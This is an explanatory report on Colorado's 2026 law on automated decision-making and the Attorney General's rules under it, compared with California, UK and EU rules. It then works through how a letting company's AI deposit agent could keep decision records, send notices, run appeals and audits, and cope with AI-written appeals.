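In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but the law never took effect, according to the AI compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). The law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

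According to the law firm Davis Polk, legislators dropped several requirements from the new version, including compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. These duties applied to whole systems, whereas the 2026 act relies much more on individuals to notice mistakes and complain.

The act leaves discrimination law in place. If an automated decision breaks that law, the company that built the software and the organisation that used it share liability according to their relative fault. The act also voids most contract terms that would shift this liability from one to the other. But a rule can be badly wrong without being discriminatory, as Robodebt's income averaging was.

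### Which decisions the act covers

The act defines automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. An AI agent that makes decisions about people fits this definition. Calculators, spam filters and ordinary spreadsheets are exempt. A general chatbot is also exempt if its terms of use forbid using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. A landlord who pastes applications into a chatbot to choose a tenant probably couldn't rely on this exemption, because he intends to use the chatbot for a consequential decision.

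To count as consequential, a decision must concern education, employment, buying or renting a home in Colorado, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. Refusals can count, and so can decisions about price or other terms if worse terms would seriously limit someone's access. Routine scheduling, customer-service triage, advertising, search and content moderation don't count.

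The software must also "materially influence" the decision. This means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending a result. Clerical uses don't count. This test is broader than the one in the GDPR's Article 22, which applies only if software decides alone. If a model ranks 200 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking has materially influenced the rejection of the other 180, even though the recruiter chose whom to interview.

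Several exemptions remove people who look covered at first. The act applies to employment only where there is, or may be, an employer and an employee, which leaves out the self-employed. It also exempts most decisions by "covered entities" under the federal health privacy law HIPAA, a term that includes health insurers and Medicaid programmes. Other insurers comply automatically in their insurance business if they fall under Colorado's separate law on insurers' algorithms. Applied to decisions like those in the earlier cases, the act would work roughly as follows:

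| Decision, if made in Colorado | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A Medicaid formula cuts home-care hours | Probably not | HIPAA exemption |
| An agency claims a welfare debt | Unclear | Public benefits count, but the agency must be "doing business in Colorado" |
| A Medicare Advantage insurer refuses nursing care | No | HIPAA exemption |
| A ride-hailing app removes a self-employed driver | Probably not | No employer and employee |
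| A bank refuses a loan | Yes | Lending is covered |
| A platform removes a photo | No | Content moderation is excluded |

Hospitals and insurers already have their own rules, and Medicare patients have five levels of appeal, which is a reason not to add another procedure. Self-employed drivers have much less protection.

### What the organisation owes

The act sets out these duties for the deploying organisation, which it calls the deployer:

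1. Before it uses the software, it must give clear notice. A prominent public notice near the transaction, such as a link beside an application form, is enough.
2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain the person's rights and offer a simple way to ask for more.
3. On request, it must give the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied this information.
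4. On request, it must also explain how to obtain and correct personal data, and offer meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".
5. It must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that it has complied, for at least three years after the decision.

The act doesn't plainly require a reason for a refusal. The 2024 act would have required the principal reasons, but the 2026 act requires a description of the decision and of the software's part in it. A landlord could write, "We refused your application because our screening software scored it below our minimum." That arguably satisfies the wording, but the applicant doesn't learn that an eviction record lowered her score. American lenders have to be more specific when they refuse credit. The notice a lender sends under federal law satisfies the Colorado act only if it also meets the state's requirements.

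The right to correct data covers factual mistakes, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If an applicant gets a false eviction record removed, the act doesn't expressly require the landlord to recalculate her score, so she should also ask for a human review.

The act sets a demanding standard for that review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. The reviewer must also know the main factors behind the output and its limitations. Uber's reviewers in Kraków would have struggled to meet this standard, judging by the evidence Uber gave the Dutch court. But an organisation that finds such a review too expensive can argue that it isn't commercially reasonable, a phrase the act doesn't define.

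The organisation can also withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it has withheld something. In the European Union, an authority or court can inspect the disputed information in private. The Colorado act provides no such check on individual claims of secrecy.

The law's rule on records is similarly loose. It lists version identifiers and logs of software changes among the things records "may include", but doesn't mention inputs or the results of an agent's tool calls. An organisation could keep three years of version numbers and still be unable to show which eviction record its agent had read. It would then struggle to prove that a reviewer had considered the evidence, so organisations have a good practical reason to keep inputs and tool results as well.

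### The Attorney General's rules

Legislators left many details to the state's Attorney General, Phil Weiser. His office filed a first draft of the rules on 11 August 2026 and took comments until 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also covers a separate state law on chatbots. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, noted that officials had asked the public to choose between two tests for when the act applies, and that the choice would determine whether the act covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

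An interim draft followed on 6 October. Under its Rule 6.1, officials would presume that software had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the software's output about the person and that output was "consistent with the outcome". The organisation could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that someone had independently examined substantial other information.

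Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that this treated a reviewer's agreement with the software as proof that the software had influenced the reviewer. The objection is a good one, because if software is right about 95 applicants in 100, a careful person who never saw its scores would also agree with it about most of them. The Chamber wanted officials to look instead at the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent work.

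Weiser's office adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text but adds that the rules were not yet final in early December. Under Rule 6.2 as Staney quotes it, an output such as a score or recommendation is presumed to have influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed it before or during that decision. The quoted test no longer includes agreement with the outcome, and a decision that went against the software now counts as evidence in the organisation's favour. The new test answers the Chamber's argument but probably covers more decisions, because a recruiter now triggers the presumption just by seeing the score.

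An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who made the decision had enough time, expertise and authority, and independently reviewed substantial information apart from the score. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else.

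The Amsterdam appeal court put a similar burden on Uber because the company had the records, and the burden makes sense here for the same reason. But an employer that believes it can rebut the presumption may decide that the act doesn't apply and send no notice. The rejected candidate then doesn't know there was a score, so she is unlikely to complain, and nobody tests the employer's evidence.

The adopted rules also give the organisation 15 days to answer a request for more information. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, so a reviewer cannot ask a second model to approve the first one's decision. The ban may also stop her from using AI to find a relevant page in a long file, which seems unnecessarily strict.

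### Objections from both sides

The Chamber's other main complaint was that the interim draft required organisations to name the particular data brokers, courts, former employers and other sources that personal data came from. Crenshaw argued that a large company can't trace everything its vendors use and should only have to give categories, such as "public records". But an applicant with someone else's eviction on her file needs to know which company supplied it so that she can write to that company, and "public records" doesn't tell her. An organisation may well be unable to trace every upstream source, but the Chamber's fallback, naming the source that supplied the data directly, would at least give her a place to start.

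The draft also treated a person's final score as personal data that they could request. Crenshaw feared that people would use scores to work out how a model operates, though one applicant's score reveals very little. The Chamber also wanted 12 months to prepare. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this doesn't bind the office later.

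The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments. They called the draft a positive step but thought that organisations could use many of its provisions to avoid responsibility. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, made the same argument at the public hearing on 26 October. The most obvious provision to check is the definition of material influence, because an organisation that falls outside it owes the person nothing under the act.

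Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, made a more specific criticism in a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. If an employer tells a rejected applicant only that it considered "employment information", she has little to dispute. If it tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the four months, the way the employer counted them, or the requirement. Thornhill asked for specific reasons like these, records of what reviewers considered, and protection against avoidable harm during a review.

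### A refused rental application

Suppose an agent handles flat applications for a Denver letting company without any employee taking part. It orders a background report on a nurse, and the report lists an eviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. The agent rejects her and offers the flat to the next applicant.

The act covers this decision because the agent processed personal data, the decision was about renting a home in Colorado, and the agent made it alone. The company should have put a notice near its application form. It must then write to the nurse, and she can ask where the data came from, correct the eviction record and request a human review. A competent reviewer would compare dates of birth and see the mistake within minutes.

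The deadlines are much too slow for her, however. If the company uses all the time it has, its letter arrives on day 30. She asks for the details at once and receives them on day 45. If she then asks for a review, the company can finish it on

30 + 15 + 45 = day 90

If she asks for the review as soon as the letter arrives, she still may not get a result until day 75. By then another tenant will have moved in, and the act doesn't require the company to keep the flat empty or offer her the next one. Thornhill's proposal to protect people during a review would matter most in a case like this. Even if she loses this flat, correcting the record could prevent the same refusal elsewhere.

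If an employee had made the final decision after seeing the agent's score, the presumption would apply. The company would have to show that the employee had done something like phone the nurse's previous landlord and check the nurse's payslips, and had not just clicked "confirm" on the agent's recommendation.

The act might not cover the nurse's case if the agent had rejected her because it flagged her payslips as possible forgeries. The act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity verification and "reporting controls required under state or federal law". The words "required under state or federal law" might limit the whole exclusion to checks that the law requires, and the act would then still cover the letting company's own forgery detector. If they limit only the reporting controls, a company could avoid the act by describing a refusal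 as fraud prevention. A narrow reading of the exclusion would be better, because people accused of fraud have particularly strong reasons to want a hearing.

### A cancelled order

If the online shop's agent cancels a customer's order for a $30 kettle because it flags her address as wrong, the act doesn't require the shop to give her notice, data or a review. The agent has processed her personal data and made a decision about her without human involvement, but buying a kettle isn't in one of the seven areas the act covers. She may still have rights under her contract and ordinary consumer law.

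The size of the loss doesn't affect whether the act applies. If the agent wrongly cancels a freelance designer's $3,000 order for a laptop she needs for work, the act still doesn't apply, even though she might lose a client. A list of covered areas is easy for companies to apply, but it can exclude serious losses in areas that legislators didn't think of.

The act excludes routine scheduling, even in a covered area such as housing, so it doesn't apply when an agent moves a flat viewing from Tuesday to Wednesday. If the agent cancels viewings only for applicants with low scores, the exclusion no longer applies, because the agent is restricting their access to housing. The shop's laptop order could also come within the act if the customer had asked to pay in instalments and the agent had refused her credit, because that would be a lending decision.

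The act does little for outsiders, although it protects anyone whom an organisation evaluates in a consequential decision, whether or not they are its customer. When the shop's agent emails a courier firm to say that a driver broke the kettle, the shop isn't making a decision about his employment. The firm makes that decision when it cuts his shifts, and its manager might not know that software wrote the email.

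### Enforcement and xAI's lawsuit

A person who doesn't receive a notice or review can't sue under the act. Only the Attorney General can enforce it. Until 2030, he must first give an organisation 60 days to fix any violation he thinks can be fixed, unless it was deliberate or repeated. The act also creates no independent body that the nurse could appeal to if the letting company upheld its own mistake.

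For the year to June 2027, legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for its new work under the law, which covers hiring, lending and renting across the state. They assumed the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week. From January 2028, the Attorney General must report each year how many cases he has filed and how many organisations he has allowed to correct violations. These figures won't show how many people asked for a review or won one.

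For now, the Attorney General can't enforce the act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had challenged the 2024 act in federal court. Scace reports a temporary restraining order on 27 April 2026, whereas Tech Jack Solutions says that Weiser agreed to a stay that day. The lawsuit continued after the new act replaced the 2024 one. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the lawsuit might delay the replacement, and in December Staney reported that a court order still blocked enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The start date is still 1 January, but a company that ignores the act runs little immediate risk, because only the Attorney General can enforce it and the court has told him to wait.

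Congress could also override the act. GLACIS found in June 2026 that no federal law had pre-empted state AI rules. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge such rules in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

### California, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Laws elsewhere cover different decisions. The table compares their main rules and shows whether each would apply if an agent rejected a rental application on its own.

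| | Colorado's act | California's ADMT regulations | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | EU AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 5 February 2026 | 2 August 2026 in the original text |
| Software's role | Materially influences the decision | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Decides without meaningful human involvement | Output forms a basis for the decision |
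| Decisions | Seven listed areas | Finance, housing, education, work and health care | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Significant effects, from listed high-risk systems |
| Information | Notice, the software's role, data sources | Notice in advance, logic and outcome on request | Information about the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Human review | If commercially reasonable | As an appeal, where the business offers one instead of an opt-out | On request | None |
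| Rental refusal | Covered | Covered if the business is large enough | Probably covered | Only in some cases |

Organisations can avoid California's test much more easily than Colorado's. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) describes the California test as covering technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The regulations don't apply if an employee understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, adds that many systems aren't covered because California's privacy law applies only to certain businesses. A landlord with three flats, for example, would probably be exempt.

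California's regulations, however, require businesses to let covered people opt out of automated treatment in advance, unless an exception applies. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Opting out before the agent rejected her would help the nurse more than a review 75 days later. California also covers independent contractors, so the self-employed cleaner whose platform closes her account could have rights there that she wouldn't have in Colorado. SB 947, a 2026 California bill on automated decisions at work, went further for employees and, as introduced, barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss them.

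The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Articles 22A to 22D generally allow organisations to make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her respond, provide human intervention if she asks, and let her contest the result. The articles make no exception for reviews that cost too much. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

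The UK test depends on how seriously a decision affects someone, so it could cover the designer's cancelled laptop order, though she would have to persuade the shop or a regulator that the effect was significant enough. The kettle almost certainly wouldn't qualify. The UK articles don't apply if an employee seriously considers the software's recommendation before rejecting a tenant, but Colorado's act still might.

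Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the organisation that made the decision. It applies even if an employee took a real part in the decision, which fills some of the gap left by Article 22 of the GDPR, but it gives no right to correct data or obtain a review. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change Article 86's own start date, but the right depends on that classification and would have little effect until the classification applies.

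Private renting isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, but assessing a person's creditworthiness is. The nurse could probably ask for an explanation under Article 86 if the letting agent rejected her because it judged she couldn't pay, but probably not if it rejected her because a previous landlord had reported noisy parties.

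## Designing records, notices and an appeal route for an agent

Colorado's act and its counterparts elsewhere require organisations to give notice and, in some cases, to offer a review, but leave most of the design to them. Suppose a letting company uses an agent to settle deposits when tenants move out. The agent compares photographs from before and after the tenancy, decides who should pay for any damage and sends the money. In November 2026 it finds a stain on a carpet and, without any employee taking part, withholds €600 of a tenant's €1,500 deposit.

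Three published frameworks help with the design. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) reviewed research from 2016 to 2021 and identified five features of a contestable system and six practices for developing one. Landau and colleagues give recommendations for government systems. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) asks what the record of a single decision must contain. None of these researchers tested whether their proposals help people overturn wrong decisions. Their arguments are good, but evidence for particular elements has to come from cases such as Idaho's budgets and Medicare's appeals.

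### The decision record

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader who has only the record and the items it cites do four things: explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, repeat it (or learn why that is impossible), and challenge it. Ten questions follow from these uses. To justify each one, Brandes imagines a record that answers the other nine and shows that a reader could no longer do at least one of the four things. The company's record could answer them like this:

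| Question | Entry for the deposit |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert? | The check-out inspector reported a 40 cm stain by the living-room window and asked the company to charge the tenant |
| Why was the matter open? | The tenant told the inspector that the stain was there when she moved in |
| What material did the decider use? | Saved copies of move-in photos 11–14, move-out photos 31–33, the inspector's note, a €600 quote for a new carpet and the November 2019 invoice for the old one |
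| Who or what decided? | The deposit agent, with its model and instruction versions. It may withhold up to €750. No human reviewer |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Lease clause 14: the tenant pays for damage beyond ordinary wear. Pricing policy, version 7: the replacement price, less the share of a carpet's ten-year life already used. The agent saw no stain in photo 12 and charged 100 per cent of the quote |
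| What was the result? | €600 withheld and €900 returned on 3 November 2026. The deduction is provisional until 3 December, or until any appeal ends |
| What does it not establish? | That the tenant stained the carpet deliberately, or would be a bad tenant elsewhere |
| What must stay true? | Photo 12 shows the same patch of carpet as photo 31 |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Software can repeat the price calculation. The agent's reading of the photos may vary |
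| How can someone challenge it? | On any ground, free of charge, through the deposits team and then an independent housing ombudsman |

The record also needs the time the software wrote it and a link to the action trace. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record written more than 24 hours after the decision, because a reader can't tell a late record from a rationalisation.

Few organisations would think to include the seventh and eighth answers. The seventh stops another landlord from treating a disputed stain as proof of bad character. The eighth shows a reviewer where to look first. For example, if a sofa covers that patch of carpet in photo 12, the agent had no evidence that the stain was new.

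The fifth answer exposes a second mistake. The carpet was seven years old, so even if the tenant stained it, under the company's own policy she owes only

€600 × (10 − 7) ÷ 10 = €180

Brandes constructed a similar example, in which a truthful record of a misapplied rule let a reader find the error by applying the rule again. Much of the value of a sufficient record is that it can document a wrong decision.

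Ordinary software should refuse to release or withhold money until every field has an entry, but a completed form may still contain nothing useful to the tenant. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that platforms had filed in the European Union's public database. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, though the exact count is uncertain because a language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. One platform had typed "VIDE", French for "empty", into the required field for facts.

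No check on the record alone can detect a plausible false account. Brandes rewrote one sample record so that a split vote became unanimous, and the altered record passed every automatic check. The company should therefore compare a sample of its records with evidence that the deposits team can't edit, such as the bank's payment log and the inspector's original photographs.

### The notice the tenant receives

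The first letter to the tenant should give her the reason for the decision, the evidence and a way to answer. It doesn't need to include model versions, though she should get them if she asks.

> Dear Ms Keane,
>
> Our automated deposit system has decided to keep €600 of your €1,500 deposit for Flat 3, 14 Mill Road. We sent the other €900 to your bank account today, 3 November.
>
> The living-room carpet has a stain about 40 cm wide by the window. You told our inspector that it was there when you moved in. The system did not find it in our photographs from that day, so it decided that you should pay. Under clause 14 of your lease, tenants pay for damage beyond ordinary wear. The €600 is the full price of a new carpet. The old carpet dates from November 2019.
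>
> We enclose both sets of photographs, the quote, the carpet invoice, clause 14 and our pricing policy.
>
> If you disagree, you can appeal until 3 December. You can reply to this letter, use the enclosed form, or phone 555 0142 and give the reference D-2041. Appealing is free, and you don't need an account. You can appeal because you think the stain was already there, the price is wrong, we used the wrong rule or we treated someone else differently, or for any other reason. A sentence is enough, and someone can write or speak for you.
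>
> We will not spend the €600 while you can still appeal. Ruth Adler, who had no part in this decision, will look at your case and answer within 10 working days. If she does not agree with you in full, we will send your case to the housing ombudsman unless you ask us not to.

Alfrink and colleagues want people to know that a decision exists and how to contest it, and to receive both an explanation and a justification. Here, the justification is clause 14 and the pricing policy. Landau and colleagues add that a notice should show people what they must present to win. The tenant can see that a photograph of the carpet from her first week would help. She can also compare the €600 with the pricing policy and find the second mistake herself.

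The suggested grounds come from *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025), which lists arguments a person might make against an automated decision, including factual errors, a wrongly applied norm and different treatment of a similar person. A tenant who has never written an appeal may find such a list useful, but nobody has tested this one on tenants. The company could show it to ten former tenants and ask them what they would do next.

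A flatmate who paid half the deposit should get the letter too, even if only Ms Keane dealt with the company.

### The appeal

The table sets out the route and shows which parts rest on evidence and which on judgment. Local law may set stricter rules for deposits, which would take priority.

| Element | Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Time to appeal | 30 days, by form, letter or phone, with a helper if the tenant wants one | Evidence from Idaho that many people can't appeal alone. The 30 days are a judgment |
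| Disputed money | The company holds the €600 in a separate account and returns the rest at once | Evidence from welfare cases of harm while people wait. Applying it to deposits is a judgment |
| Reviewer | A named employee who took no part, sees all the evidence, can phone the tenant and can return the full sum | Experiments showing that people defer to a first opinion. How much independence is enough is a judgment |
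| Deadline | 10 working days. If the company misses it, the tenant gets the money | Evidence that platforms leave disputes unanswered when silence costs them little. The length is a judgment |
| External review | The company forwards the file within 5 working days unless the tenant wins in full or declines. The ombudsman's ruling binds the company | Evidence that few people appeal and that platforms ignore non-binding rulings. Nobody has tested this combination |
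| Remedy | The money with interest, a corrected record, and a correction to anyone who received the original | Alfrink and colleagues argue for a new decision, compensation or reversal. The exact remedy is a judgment |

In one of Brandes's sample records, which concerns a photograph for an advertising campaign, publication similarly stops while a rights holder's challenge is open. Holding the tenant's €600 costs the company very little, because it can still collect the money if it wins.

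Suppose Ms Keane phones and says that a sofa hid the stain when the company took its photographs. The reviewer opens photo 12, sees the sofa, finds the edge of the stain in photo 11 and returns the €600. The reviewer should also record the wrong price as a second error, even though Ms Keane has already won. Otherwise the company will correct only the mistake about the photograph and keep charging other tenants for new carpets.

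### Where the frameworks disagree

Landau and colleagues require every contestable decision to be reproducible, whereas Brandes accepts one that can't be repeated, as long as the record includes that fact and the reason for it. The company can satisfy both by dividing the task. Ordinary software should calculate the price, since anyone can repeat a calculation exactly. The agent should only compare the photographs, and the record should include a warning that the agent's answer may vary. If the agent finds a new stain in 6 of 10 repeated runs, a person should look at the photographs before the company withholds anything.

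Landau and colleagues also want designers to choose techniques that affected people can understand. Alfrink and colleagues think that even an opaque model can meet their requirements for explanation, although a simpler one may be preferable. Alfrink and colleagues' view seems right for a decision about a deposit, because the tenant can judge the photographs herself without knowing how the model analysed them. Their view would be harder to defend if the agent predicted which tenants were likely to cause damage, because a tenant would have no similar evidence to judge.

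Researchers disagree most sharply about whether to automate the appeal itself. Dignum and colleagues model an appeal as a formal dialogue in which each side attacks the other's arguments until one side can't reply. They discuss letting a computer help settle it, or settle it outright, which would require a fixed list of permitted arguments. Alfrink and colleagues say that no appeal should be fully automatic, because a machine can't take part in a meaningful exchange about why a decision was right. That reason is weaker now than it was in 2022, because language models can produce fluent arguments. Better reasons to keep a person in the process are that a second model may miss the same things as the first, and that a fixed list will leave out some good arguments. The company can use Dignum's list to organise its form, provided the form also has a box for other arguments.

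Alfrink and colleagues also want groups to be able to appeal together, and they suggest publishing appeals so that people can compare their treatment with others'. Brandes's record covers one decision at a time. Publishing a short anonymous summary of each reversal would allow some comparison, and writing 40 a year would take little work.

### Three tiers

An organisation can't give every €30 refund the attention it gives an eviction. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) recommends safeguards in proportion to risk and proposes a score from 0 to 1 based on eight properties, including traceability and ease of contestation. The questions behind the score, such as whether people can get help, a fee waiver and a defined timetable, make a useful checklist. The score itself is less useful, because excellent logs could offset a poor appeal route in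 the total.

The tiers below depend on how much a person could lose and how much of that loss a later reversal could repair.

| | Small and easily reversed | Larger but mostly repairable | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A $30 refund | A €600 deposit | Losing a home or a livelihood |
| Before the action | Software checks that the record is complete | A second system also compares the photographs, and a person settles disagreements | The affected person sees the case and answers it, then a trained employee decides |
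| Notice | One specific reason and an upload button | The full letter with evidence | The same, before the action, with an offer of help |
| During an appeal | The organisation may keep the money | It holds the money separately | It postpones the action |
| First review | AI may grant the appeal, but a person approves any refusal | A person decides within 10 working days | A different person decides within 5 working days |
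| External review | Ordinary consumer complaints | The company forwards the file | The company forwards it for an urgent ruling |

The second system in the middle column follows a safeguard that Alfrink and colleagues describe, in which two automated systems check each other and a person examines their disagreements. The borders between the tiers and most of the deadlines are judgment calls.

Review should come before the action when a mistake would do harm that no later decision can undo. The *Mathews* factors point the same way, but the relevant loss here is only the part that a reversal can't repair. Suppose a review takes 45 minutes at €40 an hour, or €30, and catches half of all mistakes. If one in six deposit deductions is wrong and waiting for the money costs a tenant €40 in overdraft charges, reviewing every deduction in advance prevents

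1/6 × ½ × €40 ≈ €3.30 of lasting harm per case

This is much less than €30, so the company can wait for an appeal. Suppose instead that the agent refuses to renew tenancies and is wrong only once in 20 cases, but each mistake costs a family €4,000 in moving expenses and higher rent. Advance review then prevents an average loss of 1/20 × ½ × €4,000, or €100 per case, so the company should do it every time.

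A tenant's circumstances can move her case up a tier. If Ms Keane needs the €600 for the deposit on her next flat, a decision after 10 working days may come too late. The company should let her explain this, and it should answer within two days. Urgent danger can still justify acting before hearing from the person affected, as with the cleaner accused of theft, if the platform hears her side within a day or two.

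### Finding the mistakes nobody appeals

Suppose the agent makes 800 adverse decisions in a year. Tenants appeal 80 of them, and reviewers reverse 40. A manager who counts only the reversals will find 40 mistakes, while one who applies the 50 per cent reversal rate to all 800 decisions will estimate 400.

To find out, the company picks 100 of the 720 unappealed decisions at random and has reviewers examine them as if the tenants had appealed. They find 12 wrong, which implies

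720 × 12/100 ≈ 86 uncontested errors

A sample of 100 leaves a lot of room for chance. A 95 per cent interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from 7.0 to 19.8 per cent of the 720, or from about 50 errors to about 143. With the 40 reversals, the best estimate is 126 mistakes in 800 decisions, or roughly one in six. Appeals caught about a third of them:

40 ÷ (40 + 86) ≈ 32 per cent

That share ranges from 22 to 44 per cent across the interval. The audit may also miss errors because reviewers can't see evidence that tenants never sent, such as a photograph kept on a phone. Phoning 20 tenants in the sample would show how often this happens. Some of the 40 reversals may also reflect new evidence, as with Medicare appeals.

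The audit takes 75 hours and costs €3,000 at €40 an hour. If the average deduction is €600 and each mistaken deduction was wrong in full, tenants are owed about €52,000 that nobody has claimed.

The company should refund the 12 tenants at once, but it also needs to find the other 74 or so. The records help if they give the cause of each error. If 7 of the 12 tenants paid the full price for an old item, as Ms Keane nearly did, there are probably about 50 such cases among the 720. Ordinary software can find them by searching for deductions where the agent charged the full quote for something more than a year old.

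### When to change the rule

Robodebt showed why someone must have a duty to act when reviews expose a bad rule. Besides a ruling against the rule itself, the letting company could let three or more errors with the same cause in an audit of 100 decisions trigger that duty. An audit would reach this threshold less than a tenth of the time if the cause affected 1 per cent of decisions, and about nine times in ten if it affected 5 per cent.

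A named manager then has five working days to stop the agent from making that kind of deduction, and 30 days to correct the rule or ask the ombudsman to settle it. The seven pricing errors easily pass the threshold. These numbers are judgments, and a company whose decisions cost people more should set them lower.

Landau and colleagues recommend a different warning sign, a high rate of challenges, which may mean a system needs to be redesigned or retired. They also want an "off-ramp", a way for an organisation to stop using automation it has already paid for. The letting company could take away the agent's power to withhold money if two audits in a row put the lower end of the error interval above 5 per cent. Relying on the number of challenges would be riskier, because AI has made appeals much easier to write.

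### Appeals written with AI

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services where AI had increased the number or complexity of requests. They started with 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and kept 84 cases in which officials or reputable outsiders blamed AI. In 87 per cent of these, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attribute most of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Some letters to these courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

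Because of how these 84 cases were selected, they can't show how common the problem is or how much of it AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues think the effects so far are moderate and that most governments could cope, though often by making services harder to use.

The best statistics come from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people without lawyers brought 16.8 per cent of non-prisoner civil cases in fiscal 2025, up from a long-term average of about 11 per cent. By mid-2025, filings and orders in the first 180 days of these cases were 158 per cent above their pre-AI average. The share of sampled complaints containing AI-written text rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in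 *The New Pro Se*, reports nearly the same rise in self-representation, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent. Because both studies use federal filings, the second is more a check on the first than independent evidence.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy agree that their study is descriptive, since everyone got access to the same tools at once. But AI is probably a large part of the explanation, because the share had been stable for two decades, including through the 2008 recession, and it rose mostly in cases that depend on writing a clear account of events.

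A surge in claims can leave a tribunal with less time for people with good cases, as has happened at Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes. The Commission received 44,039 claims in the first ten months of its 2025–26 financial year, almost as many as in the whole of the previous year, according to The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’ on Fair Work Commission*. QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026) reports the Commission's president as saying that the workload grew by more than 70 per cent in three years and that the labour market doesn't explain this. The Commission has shortened its settlement conferences, which So (2026), in *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads*, attributes to limited funding as well as the caseload.

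Complaints bodies report similar pressure. The Property Ombudsman in the UK, whose work is closest to the deposit example, received over 50 per cent more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as one cause, alongside new rights for renters and greater awareness of them. A Welsh council has noticed more social services complaints that were probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Ireland's data protection regulator now asks people to send "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

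Much of this evidence concerns new claims rather than appeals, and none of it shows that the extra cases are worthless. AI also helps people who used to give up. Wolters Kluwer (2026) quotes the Fair Work Commission's explanation that AI tools make applying easier, both emotionally and practically, and make applicants more confident about their prospects. If AI leads some of the 86 wrongly charged tenants to appeal, the letting company's process is working better than before.

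The reversal rate may still fall. Suppose AI raises the number of appeals from 80 to 320, and the extra 240 tenants resemble those in the audit. About 12 per cent of them, or 29, would win. Reversals would rise from 40 to 69, but the reversal rate would drop from 50 to 22 per cent. A manager might conclude that tenants are now filing frivolous appeals, even though the company is correcting more mistakes than before.

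### Fees, triage and more staff

A fee is the quickest way to reduce the number of appeals, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that obstacles deter poorer and more vulnerable people most. They also note that fees don't shorten long submissions, such as a 4,000-page letter. They found that governments added some kind of obstacle in response to 14 of the 84 surges. The federal filing fee of $405 didn't prevent the surge that Shah and Levy describe.

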